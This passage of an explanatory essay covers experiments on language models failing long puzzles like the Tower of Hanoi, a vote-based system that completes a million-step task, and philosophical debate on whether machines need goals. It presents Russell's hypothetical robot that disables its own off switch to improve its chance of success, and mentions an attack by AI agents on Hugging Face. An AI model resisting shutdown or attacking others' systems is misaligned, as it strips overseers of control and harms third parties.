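The token limit explains less than it seems to. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of space.

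Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer explains these failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so length can't be the whole explanation. It solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three, because few sequences of moves work in those cases. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

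### Small errors in long solutions

Performance can collapse suddenly on long puzzles without a sudden failure of reasoning, because small errors add up over many moves, as they do in long office tasks. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with ten, even though it is equally accurate on each move.

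*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched the one expected if small random errors were adding up.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random token selection as a source of such errors. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and it still collapsed. But the most likely token can also be wrong. Better evidence for their view is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the risk of error per move were the same for every puzzle size, we wouldn't expect the model to go wrong sooner on the larger puzzle. The risk probably rises with the number of disks a model has to keep track of.

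If the errors are small, a system can catch them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, report that their system completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. Most of them work at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT company. Their system works like this:

1. It splits the task into single moves. Each request to a language model contains only what the model needs for the next move.
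2. It sends the same request several times and counts the answers as votes.
3. It throws out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because these often contain other mistakes.
4. It accepts a move once that move is k votes ahead of every other.

If a model is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree with each other, the chance of accepting the right move is:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

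With p = 0.99 and the 1,048,575 moves that 20 disks require, a system that accepts the first answer (k = 1) has practically no chance of finishing without an error. It finishes correctly about 34 per cent of the time with k = 3 and about 99 per cent with k = 4. These figures assume that each attempt goes wrong independently of the others, because voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

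Meyerson and colleagues used fairly small models without long reasoning. A sceptic can fairly say that people did the hard part by deciding how to divide the task. Most work doesn't come in identical steps with one right answer each, so the method won't transfer easily to running a company. But the result shows that a system built around a model can solve a long puzzle even when the model fails at it alone.

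Shojaee and colleagues would probably be unimpressed by such aids. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison makes sense if the question is whether the model can reason. But effectiveness depends on whether the whole system gets the job done, and engineers are allowed to use software.

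Newer models have given mixed results. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that real reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests that models use unreliable rules of thumb. But by their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move also produces a steep fall, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

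By contrast, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro did well on planning problems even when they were disguised. Its written working grew steadily longer with the number of steps, as you would expect if it was following them one by one.

The Apple experiment also didn't include any people. Someone who had to write down all 255 moves for eight disks, without pegs to look at, would probably make a mistake. The results are good evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long sequences, which matters a great deal for practical work. They don't show that people are better at these puzzles, or that later systems must fail in the same way.

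### Do machines need goals of their own?

The philosopher Tim Crane thinks AGI is impossible in principle. *Kann KI denken?*, a short report in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, summarises his debate with fellow philosopher Simon Rippon in January 2026. Crane argued that every computer program needs a defined goal, and that general intelligence has none because it can't be reduced to a single task, so there can't be a program for it.

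Rippon replied that developers now train systems by feedback instead of programming every step, and that we can recognise intelligent behaviour even if we can't define it exactly. If computers increasingly combine language, logic and vision, they might become generally intelligent, whatever happens inside them. Crane warned against looking only at behaviour, and Rippon answered that much of human intelligence is unconscious too.

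Rippon's argument seems stronger, because training a model on a narrow goal can produce much broader abilities. Predicting the next token is a definite goal, and models trained on it learned to translate, write programs and explain jokes. Even if Crane denied that this amounts to general intelligence, his argument wouldn't show that a machine can't outperform people at each of those tasks, or that a company can't combine several programs that each have a clear goal.

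Searle drew a more practical conclusion from the lack of real goals in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent machine might pursue its goals at humanity's expense. Searle answered that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, and that we only interpret their behaviour as if they did. Deep Blue didn't even know that it was playing chess. Since a machine without desires can't want to harm us, he saw no reason to fear that it would set out to do so.

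This argument relies on the Chinese Room to show that a program has no mental life, and then infers that it cannot pursue goals dangerously. That inference is doubtful. Bostrom uses "goal" to mean something that a system's actions reliably bring about, and "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Neither requires the system to feel anything. Stuart Russell similarly argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that we should worry about a machine's competence, not about whether it is conscious.

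Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose its program calculates a 90 per cent chance of success if it leaves its off switch working, because somebody might press it, and 99 per cent if it disables the switch first. A program that always picks the plan with the best chance will disable the switch, provided nothing in its objective counts against doing so. It can do this without fearing being turned off or wanting coffee, because it only has to compare the two probabilities.

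Searle could reply that this objective is really the programmer's, which is a good point about who is to blame, but the robot is no worse at achieving it. Deep Blue also had no desire to win when it beat Kasparov at chess.

You can agree with Searle about consciousness and still reject his conclusion about performance. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith does something like this in *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?*, a September 2026 interview in Nautilus. He thinks that consciousness depends on nervous systems and the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms. He sees a language model as an enormous map of how people use language, which produces a plausible continuation of whatever you give it and doesn't keep ruminating between replies. He would sooner credit an industrial robot with the beginnings of a point of view, if it acts on what it senses and learns from the results.

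In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. When an interviewer asked Godfrey-Smith whether the attack had changed his mind about machine consciousness, he said it hadn't, because such systems can be "extraordinary in what they can do" without being conscious or even close to it.
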